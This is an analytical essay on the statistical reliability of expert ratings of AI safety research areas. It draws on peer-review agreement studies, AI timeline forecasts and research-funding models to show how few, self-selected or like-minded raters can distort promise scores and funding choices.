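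Asking forty experts instead of four largely solves the problem of having too few raters. It makes the group more representative only if the added experts come from other fields, and it doesn't correct mistaken assumptions that almost everyone in AI safety shares. A standard error measures only the uncertainty from having few raters, so the total uncertainty about a score is usually larger.

### Standard errors for promise scores

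A promise score is the product of two averages, so an error in either one carries over. If the average for importance is 0.1 too high, the promise score is too high by 0.1 times the average for tractability. For two averages with independent errors, the standard error of the product is approximately

√(T² × v(I) ÷ n(I) + I² × v(T) ÷ n(T))

where I and T are the averages for importance and tractability, v is the variance of the ratings behind each average, and n is the number of people who gave them.

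Nine people rated the oversight and monitoring of LLM agents. O'Brien and colleagues report averages of 4.67 and 4.22 for this area, with variances of 0.50 and 0.44. The sum under the root is

4.22² × 0.50 ÷ 9 + 4.67² × 0.44 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.06

and the standard error is its square root, about 1.4. The table gives the result for this area and four others.

| Research area | Raters (importance / tractability) | Promise score | Standard error |
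|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16 / 16 | 18.6 | 0.8 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 / 15 | 17.4 | 1.0 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 9 / 9 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 / 12 | 13.1 | 2.5 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 7 / 6 | 10.9 | 2.9 |

The differences in standard error are only partly due to the number of raters. Verifiable architectures had more raters than oversight of LLM agents, but its standard error is larger because its raters disagreed much more, with variances of 2.63 and 2.97. The 90% interval for oversight runs from about 17 to 22. The usual multiplier of 1.64 standard errors is slightly too small for so few raters, and an average of nine answers needs 1.86.

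These figures depend on the assumptions that the raters answered independently of one another and that errors in the two averages are unrelated. The second is doubtful when the same people give both ratings, since someone who is enthusiastic about an area may rate it highly on everything. If the correlation between a person's two ratings were 0.5, the standard error for oversight would rise from 1.4 to 1.8. If people tended to consider the most important problems the hardest, the standard error would fall. The individual answers needed to calculate the actual correlation are unpublished.

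Some individual ratings can still be worked out from the published average and variance. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a neural network that carry out particular computations. Only two sets of seven ratings fit the average of 3.43 and variance of 2.95: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In both, nobody chose "Neutral". Most of the raters thought that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk and two or three thought that it would not, so the average doesn't reflect lukewarm support among the raters.

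### Three identical answers

For the top-ranked area, emergence and task-specific scaling patterns, the three importance ratings are identical, so their variance in the formula is zero, which implies that the average importance rating has no error.

Three experts can easily give the same rating by chance, so a variance of zero among their ratings is very weak evidence of what a fourth would have said. If half of all comparable experts would choose "Strongly Agree", three picked at random would all choose it one time in eight. If 70% would, it would happen about one time in three.

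The tractability ratings for this area also add uncertainty. Four people gave an average rating of 4.25, so their individual ratings must have been (5, 4, 4, 4), (5, 5, 4, 3) or (5, 5, 5, 2). Even with no error in importance, the standard error of the promise score would be 1.3, 2.4 or 3.8, respectively.

A more sensible approach is to use the variance from an area with more raters. The variances for oversight of LLM agents give the top area's score of 21.25 a standard error of about 2.4. This standard error may still be too low, because oversight of LLM agents is one of the areas where raters agreed most.

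The same difficulty affects 34 of the 76 ranked areas, including eight of the top 15. In each of these 34, four or fewer people rated at least one of the two statements. None of them is among the 15 areas with published variances, which all had at least five raters.

### Who answered and what they chose to rate

The standard errors above treat the raters as a random sample of experts, which they were not. O'Brien and colleagues give their response rate as 10.6%, although 53 of 515 is 10.3%. A low response rate biases the average only if the people who answered would give different ratings, on average, from those who didn't. The bias equals the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

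Nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer, so even a modest difference between their views and those of the people who did could matter. If their ratings would have been half a point lower, the average for everyone invited would be about 0.45 points below the published one. Lowering both averages for oversight of LLM agents by that amount reduces its promise score from 19.7 to 15.9, or by more than two and a half standard errors. There is no evidence for a difference of that size or in that direction, but the standard error wouldn't reflect it if there were one.

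The raters also chose their own fields. Someone who has spent years on a problem probably knows best how hard it is, but has reasons to call it important and say $10 million would help. The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether people favoured their own work.

They argue that asking everyone about their own field should make any such bias more uniform across areas. If all fields overrated themselves equally, the scores would be too high but the order would hardly change. The results give some reason to doubt that fields behave alike. The four areas in the category on the general understanding of deep learning averaged only 2.00 to 2.67 for importance and rank 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Their raters presumably also chose the category because they knew it, but they didn't inflate its importance. They may have been franker than raters elsewhere, which would explain part of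 their areas' low rank.

Self-selection also weakens one of the survey's main findings. O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or 5 on both statements, and they call this broad optimism "a strong signal" for funders. But each respondent rated about ten areas, mostly in their own field. Even if each area had only a one-in-three chance of getting a 4 or 5 on both statements, independently of the others, a respondent who rated ten areas would have a 98% chance of scoring at least one that highly. One would expect this result from people who think something in their field deserves money.

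Choosing by category can also make the opinions of one small group look like several independent results in the published table. Three of the top five areas, the evaluations for CBRN risks, deception and cyber capabilities, belong to one category, and each had three or four raters, probably the same few people. The area in first place is from a different category and also had three or four raters. Four of the top five places may therefore reflect the opinions of only about eight people. If the evaluation specialists were generally generous, all three of their areas rose together, and a funder who treats the three high scores as independent evidence that evaluations are promising is counting the same opinions three times.

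That category's fourth area, evaluations of automated AI research and development, is one of the 29 left out of the ranking for lack of ratings. A funder who needs a provisional figure for it would do better to start from the average of the other three areas, which is almost 20, and attach a very wide margin than to treat the missing score as zero.

The ranking also leaves out "methods for mitigating power concentration in AI", although the Summit attendees wanted more resources for a closely related problem, takeover by people using AI. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list. In February 2025, the team wrote to 45 more experts in underrepresented categories, but the responses remained uneven.

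### Different experts, different averages

The choice of experts can affect a score more than the number who respond. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience of AI, after writing to 1,090. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated statements on the same kind of agreement scale that O'Brien and colleagues used.

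| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

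The whole sample averaged 3.13, or slight agreement, on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. For a panel of equal numbers of safety researchers and academics, with each group's opinions unchanged, the average would have been 2.42, on the side of disagreement. A larger sample with the original mix would estimate the 3.13 more precisely, but would not show that the average depends on the mix.

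The safety researchers' averages are uncertain. All nine that Field reports are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through one fellowship in Cambridge. Still, the gap of 1.7 points on the first statement is large, and its direction is unsurprising, since people who think the risk is overstated seldom choose to work on it.

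An expert who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe has little reason to give a high impact rating to work meant to prevent one. Of the 43 people who answered the demographic questions in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 84% named computer science or machine learning as their main expertise and 7% named public policy or governance. Their answers don't show how many were worried about severe harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their areas of expertise and use the answers in the analysis, which would at least show whether people who work in a field rate it differently from people in neighbouring fields.

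### Agreement between conference reviewers

Without the individual answers, nobody outside the team can calculate how well the survey's raters agreed across areas. Better data exist on agreement among people who review scientific papers and grant applications. These reviewers judge quality more often than impact on risk, but like the survey's raters, they put numbers on things that are hard to measure.

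The largest machine learning experiments took place at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They split the reviewers into two groups at random and divided the more senior area chairs by hand, so that both groups covered the necessary expertise (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report both sets of results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

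| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The disagreement rate of 23% would be higher without the many papers that both committees rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. Some of these decisions were close, and disagreement fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go either way.

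The two committees agreed less when choosing only the very best papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. This may be partly because they also considered how many people a paper would interest. Still, a funder who supports five areas out of 105 faces a similar problem, because they must distinguish among the top candidates, where these reviewers agreed least.

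The experiment also shows that unanimous agreement in a small group can be misleading. For 24 papers, everyone on one committee agreed to accept and everyone on the other agreed to reject. Neither committee could have told from its own reviews that the decision was in doubt. Three ratings of 5 for the same research area could be just as misleading.

### Grant reviewers and the range of applications

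Grant reviewers have done worse on some tests. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They concluded that the result seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a university news article (Hamilton, 2018), quotes the team as surprised that each reviewer was consistent, while different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

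The usual measure in such studies is inter-rater reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers of the same application. A value of 1 means reviewers always agree, and 0 means knowing one reviewer's score doesn't help to predict another's. Pier and colleagues estimated it at 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

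Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) objected in *When zero may not be zero* that all 25 applications had already won funding, which placed them in roughly the top 18%. Reliability falls when applications are similar, even if reviewers are equally careful. For instance, if true differences between applications have a variance of 1 and reviewers' errors have a variance of 2, the reliability of one review is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. In a selected group whose true differences have a variance of only 0.25, it is 0.25 ÷ 2.25, or 0.11. With few reviewers per application, the estimated reliability can also be exactly zero when the true reliability is higher.

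Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 when they used the full range of applications to the NIH and to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. This figure seems to be for the average of about three reviewers, since *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* lists it with other results for several reviewers combined. The equivalent for one reviewer is about 0.33, which is still higher than the zero reliability Pier and colleagues found, but by less than it first appears.

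Their objection defeats the claim that peer review is arbitrary in general. It is less reassuring for a funder who has already removed the weak proposals and must choose between strong ones, because the remaining proposals also span a narrow range of quality. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. The contrast partly reflects where the funding line lay, since the two reviewers' scores were further apart for the poorer applications.

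The most extensive recent evidence is from Norway. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and used 89,284 of them in its main analysis. The reliability of a single review was 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The average of the three to five reviews an application typically received had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, which researchers often call good, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

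These projections use a standard formula, in which the average of n reviews has a reliability of n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of a single review. If ratings of AI safety areas had an r of 0.25, which is only a guess based on grant review, the average of four ratings would have a reliability of 0.57 and the average of sixteen would have 0.84.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers with specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Specialists may notice issues on which informed people can reasonably differ, or funders may send them the hardest cases. Adjusting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer usually was reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. In the AI safety survey, three of the top five areas were rated by only a few people. The small effect of adjusting for leniency is some reassurance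 that lenient raters don't explain those high scores, though the raters may still have shared an enthusiasm for their own field.

One of the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam, had both the closest agreement between reviewers and the lowest reliability. Its reviewers gave nearly every application a similar score, so they agreed closely, but their scores did little to distinguish between applications. Low variance in a research area's ratings therefore doesn't prove that raters could tell it apart from other areas.

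Reviewers may also find impact harder to agree on than method. In *Assessing the Reliability of the SICOT Orthopaedic Research Award Selection Process*, eight judges scored research projects twice, about three months apart. Their overall reliability was 0.29 the first time and 0.19 the second. Methodology had the highest reliability of any criterion (0.62) and clinical relevance had the lowest (0.34), although their intervals overlap. At NeurIPS in 2021, two sets of committees reviewed the same group of papers. One set flagged 23 for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Rating impact involves judging relevance and possible harm, so the reliability of impact ratings could well be at the lower end of what these studies found.

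### Errors that raters share

High reliability means that another group of similar experts would give similar scores. The ratings could still be inaccurate, because both groups could make the same mistake.

To see how much a common mistake matters, divide each rater's error into a part that all raters share and a part that is their own. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's total error and ρ (rho) the fraction of it that is shared. Averaging the answers of n people divides the individual part by n but leaves the shared part as it was, so the variance of the average is

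σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

When ρ = 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n, the basis of the ordinary standard error. With ρ = 0.3 and sixteen raters, it is σ² × (0.3 + 0.7/16), or 0.34σ². The average of three independent raters has about the same variance, 0.33σ². The table shows how many independent raters groups of different sizes are equivalent to.

| Raters asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
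|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A group of raters, however large, gives no more information than 1/ρ independent raters would. At ρ = 0.3, going from 16 raters to 100 adds the equivalent of less than half an independent rater.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, because nobody has measured ρ for ratings of AI safety work. ρ can't be estimated from the ratings themselves, since an error that all raters share doesn't make them disagree. For the same reason, the published variances include only the errors that differ between raters. Allowing for shared error with ρ = 0.3 removes most of the advantage of having sixteen raters. It raises the standard error from 0.8 to 2.3 for detecting latent capabilities, from 1.4 to 3.2 for oversight of LLM agents, and from 2.9 to 5.7 for feature and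 circuit analysis.

Even this adjustment is crude, because it makes the shared error largest where raters visibly disagree. The shared error may instead be largest where raters agree closely, if they agree because they have all accepted the same argument. The adjustment also treats shared errors about importance and tractability as unrelated. An analyst could report results for several values of ρ, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so that readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the value chosen.

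There is some evidence that discussion creates shared error. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement before and after simulated review panels met, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but agreement between different panels was −0.05, about the level expected by chance.

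If the applications differed in quality, at least some of the panels must have come to agree more without becoming more accurate. Taken at face value, the figures imply a ρ of about 0.67 within a panel, so a panel of any size would be worth at most one and a half independent raters. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for general use, because these applications also came from a narrow range. But it is a reason to be suspicious of the agreement that Sempere's six researchers reached after an hour of discussion, and to collect ratings before people talk.

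The respondents to O'Brien and colleagues rated areas separately, so any error they share must come from something other than discussing the ratings, such as the same papers, training or professional circles. Field found that beliefs about AI tend to cluster. People who expect future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that a misbehaving system can be turned off. Another group expects advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and worries about catastrophe. The ratings of ten people from one cluster may therefore all reflect a single judgement about what AI will be like.

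Recruiting raters from groups that are likely to make different mistakes therefore helps more than recruiting more raters of the same kind. With ρ = 0.3, 16 raters from one group are equivalent to 2.9 independent raters, and 32 are equivalent to 3.1. But 16 raters split evenly between two groups whose shared errors are unrelated are equivalent to 5.2.

This works only if both groups know enough to give useful ratings. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field takes this as a sign that better explanations would change minds, but perhaps people who find the arguments unconvincing stop reading about them. Averaging the two groups would hide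 their disagreement, so a funder learns more from each group's average and the number of people in it.

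## Time horizons that ratings leave out

Experts can agree on everything about a project and still rate it differently because they disagree about when AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects the danger in 2028 will see little value in a tool that arrives in 2031, while someone who expects it in 2040 may consider the same tool excellent. If the question mentions no dates, each expert assumes their own timeline, and the average combines ratings based on different assumptions.

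A single score can leave four different times unstated. Suppose a research group asks for $10 million to build a data centre from which nobody can steal an AI model.

- The work takes time to yield results. This data centre would open in 2030.
- The rater counts benefits only up to some date. This sets the time horizon of the rating, the period within which the work must pay off for its effect to count. Someone who looks three years ahead gives the data centre no credit, and someone who looks twenty years ahead counts sixteen years of use.
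- The danger arrives at a certain time. If spies steal a dangerous model in 2028, the data centre opens two years too late.
- The rating itself stays valid for only so long. If an AI company announces next year that it will build a similar data centre anyway, the grant's counterfactual impact falls and today's score is out of date.

Nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, but each rater has an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Few surveys of impact include a question about it.

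Experts' ratings can change greatly with the period they are asked about. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts rated how severe global risks would be over the next two years and over the next ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten. A question that gave no period could have produced either ranking or a blend of the two.

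These are rankings of dangers, but a funder chooses between pieces of work. If preventing harm from AI takes eight years of research, the low ranking of that harm over a two-year horizon is not a reason to delay the research.

### Two years for tractability, no date for importance

In the survey of 105 research areas, the tractability statement covers what about $10 million would achieve over the next two years, but the importance statement gives no time frame. An expert who expects an area's problems to take thirty years to solve, and AI to become dangerous in five, can still strongly agree that a solution would significantly reduce the risk.

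Multiplying importance by tractability penalises research that starts slowly but not research that finishes late. Suppose one line of research shows no measurable progress for three years, then solves its problem in year five. Another makes clear progress within two years but needs twenty to finish. If both get a 5 for importance, the first might get a 2 for tractability and a promise score of 10, while the second gets a 4 and a score of 20. But if AI becomes dangerous in year eight, only the first will have solved its problem in time.

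O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage slow or expensive research. To compensate, they list nine areas with large gaps between importance and tractability. Here are eight of them, with the tractability each would need to reach a promise score of 17, the lowest score among the top 15.

| Research area | Mean importance | Mean tractability | Tractability needed for a score of 17 |
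|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 3.58 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 3.72 |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration (an AI copying itself elsewhere) | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 3.78 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 3.72 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.25 |
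| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 4.25 |

Confidential computing would need only 0.29 more points of tractability, and access control 0.83. A longer period could easily raise their ratings by that much, although it would raise the ratings of other areas too.

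The ninth area, "mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning", already scores 17.5 and is one of the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues call most promising. Their executive summary also lists it among eight areas that are important but "not tractable" with $10 million over two years, so a funder could find it under both headings. (The eight are presumably those with a gap of at least one point, which leaves out iterated distillation.) "Not tractable" is also a strong description of the others, since only two of the nine average below 3 ("Neutral").

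O'Brien and colleagues infer that the hard areas need more time and money. They recommend that funders start programmes in AI-specific cyber and infrastructure security that last two to five years and cost more than $10 million, but no respondent rated such a programme. Someone who disagreed with the tractability statement may have thought that two years was too short, that $10 million was too little, or that money wouldn't help because too few people have the skills. A five-year programme would help only with the first problem, a larger budget only with the second, and training with the third.

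The two-year period has also almost run out. Even for the last people to respond, it ends in March 2027.

### Two projects and two forecasters

AI timelines can change how projects rank. For example, project A takes two years and would reduce risk by 4 units, while project B takes six years and would reduce it by 10. Each project reduces risk only if it finishes before the critical period, when advanced AI is at its most dangerous.

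Ruth and Hugh agree about both projects. Ruth thinks there is a 75% chance that the critical period comes after year 2 and a 25% chance that it comes after year 6. Hugh's probabilities are 95% and 70%.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 × 0.75 = 3.0 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 |
| Hugh | 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 | 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 |
| Average | 3.4 | 4.75 |

Ruth prefers A, and Hugh prefers B. To find the break-even point, write p₂ for the chance that the critical period comes after year 2 and p₆ for the chance that it comes after year 6. The projects are equally good when

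4 × p₂ = 10 × p₆, or p₆ ÷ p₂ = 0.4

The ratio p₆ ÷ p₂ is the chance that the critical period hasn't begun by the end of year 6, given that it hadn't begun by the end of year 2. B is better if this chance is above 40%. It is 33% for Ruth and 74% for Hugh. If the critical period has the same chance of beginning each year until it begins, the break-even chance is about 20.5% a year, which corresponds to a median start three years from now.

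B is ahead by 1.35 units on average, but a funder who sees only the averages can't tell that Ruth prefers A. Choosing B is still reasonable if the funder trusts Ruth and Hugh equally, because Ruth thinks A is slightly better and Hugh thinks B is much better. A is the better choice only if the funder puts more than 86% of the weight on Ruth's forecast, and the funder can't calculate that threshold from the averages alone. The averages also don't show the reason for the disagreement, so the funder might pay for a closer study of the projects even though Ruth and Hugh differ only in their forecasts about AI.

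Averaging their dates would be worse. Suppose Ruth's median for the critical period is year 4 and Hugh's is year 10. A funder who assumes the critical period will come in year 7, the average, would expect B to finish in time and credit it with all 10 units, though even Hugh credits it with only 7.

A rating's time horizon can make both forecasts irrelevant. If raters are told to count only benefits in the next five years, Ruth and Hugh will both give B a zero, whatever they think about AI.

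### What forecasters currently expect

Published AI timelines differ much more than Ruth's and Hugh's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the timelines of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its newest forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

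For context, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the average of nearly 2,000 AGI forecasts on the website Metaculus. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

| Who answered, and when | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
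| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same researchers | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | AGI, including general robotic abilities | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

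Part of this spread comes from how the questions are worded. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave dates 56 years apart for two events that sound almost the same, and according to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey are not sure why. A rater who answered "about 2042" to one wording might have answered 2098 to the other.

The forecasts also depend on assumptions. The experts' median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, where "arriving" means that most of the panel comes to agree that it exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a funder who expects governments or companies to impose a pause should use later dates than theirs.

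Lifland and colleagues base their forecast mainly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their methods then put the arrival of an AI that could replace a company's human researchers between February 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

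Outsiders can't check the METR report properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes forecasts of this kind with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that at OpenAI, the length of real tasks AI completes reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on the new forecasts, Zvi estimates a bit less than a 50% chance that AI capable of fully automating AI research will arrive in 2027.

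Recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This suggests that the superforecasters' date of 2047 may be too late, but 18 months of data is too little to tell whether the right date is 2030 or 2040.

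Much of this disagreement doesn't affect a choice like the one between A and B. Suppose both projects start now and AGI marks the critical period. Anyone whose median forecast for AGI is 2033 or later gives at least a 50% chance that the critical period comes after year 6. For them, B is worth at least 5 units and A is worth at most 4. Metaculus forecasters and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts should therefore both choose B, even though their forecasts are 17 years apart.

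A very early median doesn't always favour A either. A rater might give a 55% chance that the critical period comes within two years and a 25% chance that it comes after year 6, because they think that if AGI doesn't come very soon, it will probably take much longer. Their median is less than two years away, but A is worth 1.8 units to them and B is worth 2.5. A median alone often won't settle the choice, so a funder needs each rater's probabilities for the dates when the projects would finish.

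### The Summit vote on misaligned AI

The survey of 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security collected AI timelines and opinions on resources from the same people, which is rare. The organisers asked for the year by which there was "a 50% chance we will have developed AGI". They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers adopted it. The median answer was 2033, the mean was 2034, and the range was 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight respondents also answered an optional question about a 25% chance, with a median of 2030. One respondent said their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs, because they expected robots to be the limiting factor.

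The organisers asked whether, on the current margin, the community tackling existential risks (such as human extinction) should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields. AI-enabled takeover by people had the highest average, +0.78 on the scale from −2 to +2, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more for it. "Better futures", work on making the long-term future good as well as safe, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, which the organisers called perhaps the most surprising result for this audience.

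That average combines two groups with opposite opinions. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers attribute the negative average almost entirely to the people with longer timelines. They don't give each group's average in their text, but if 25 people averaged +0.30 and 34 averaged −0.46, the overall average would be −0.14. A reader who saw only the overall average would think attendees were close to indifferent.

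The survey doesn't show why timelines and votes are correlated. People with longer timelines may think that today's research on misaligned AI will be obsolete by the time it matters, or that companies will solve the problem themselves. They may also consider the risk smaller, though the evidence for this is weak. Across all respondents, the correlation between the AGI date and the estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was −0.25, so differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

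One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, then recommended memos by its central figures, several of which promoted human takeover as a priority. The commenter thought that presenting the votes as agreement among leaders in the field created an echo chamber, and guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter named five schools of thought that the Summit might have missed, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

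The organiser who replied agreed that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter implied. The organisers highlighted some memos at the start but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted memos did poorly. Many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

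Selection affects the timelines as well. A third commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. The median of 2033 therefore probably comes from a group with unusually short timelines. Metaculus forecasters had the same median that month, but they also chose whether to take part.

The two readings of "on the current margin" affect the resource votes more directly, since only attendees who divided a fixed budget had to vote for less of anything. The −0.14 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people read the question each way. One respondent's comment suggests a third reading. They thought all the issues deserved much more support, so they voted according to which seemed most neglected.

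Everyone had the same reading list, so it can't easily explain why people with short and long timelines voted differently on misaligned AI. The ambiguous wording of the question could explain the difference only if the two groups tended to interpret it differently. People who work on misaligned AI might also expect AGI sooner and favour their own field, in which case changing their timelines wouldn't change their votes. The organisers could have tested this by asking each person how they would vote if AGI were certain to arrive in 2030, and how they would vote if it were certain to arrive in 2045.

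### Putting a price on delay

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) that the same amount of work on a risk can do far more good at one time than at another. People see distant dangers poorly, so research on a specific danger is usually better aimed when the danger is close. But a field's direction is easier to set early, and people who improve their own skills or recruit others early have longer to benefit. Some research must also happen in sequence, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start.

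Ord concluded that the decade ending in 2024 should bring more work on direction, skills and growth, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. Someone who expects AGI in 2033 might think it is now time for research on specific risks, while someone who expects it in 2060 might want another decade of building the field.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that put numbers on these considerations. The models compare programmes that bring people into AI safety research. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is one year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making AI withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. For one participant, the number of QARYs is

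scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

Scientist-equivalence measures other roles in units of research scientists, with a PhD student counting as a tenth of one. A programme's benefit is its participants' total minus what they would have produced without it, so it is an estimate of counterfactual impact.

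The time discount makes research done a year from now worth 20% less than research done today, so a research year today is worth about six research years done eight years from now. The models' documentation justifies this by the growth of research fields. If interpretability had started a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. This is Ord's point about growth, but his point about distant dangers supports the opposite view, that later research is better because it can use more advanced models. If research gains 20% in value each year, a research year today is worth only 0.23 of one done eight years from now, which differs from the discounted value by a factor of about 26.

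A simplified programme in the documentation shows how much the discount matters. It costs $200,000 and supports ten students, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, none of them would do relevant research. The benefit is

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

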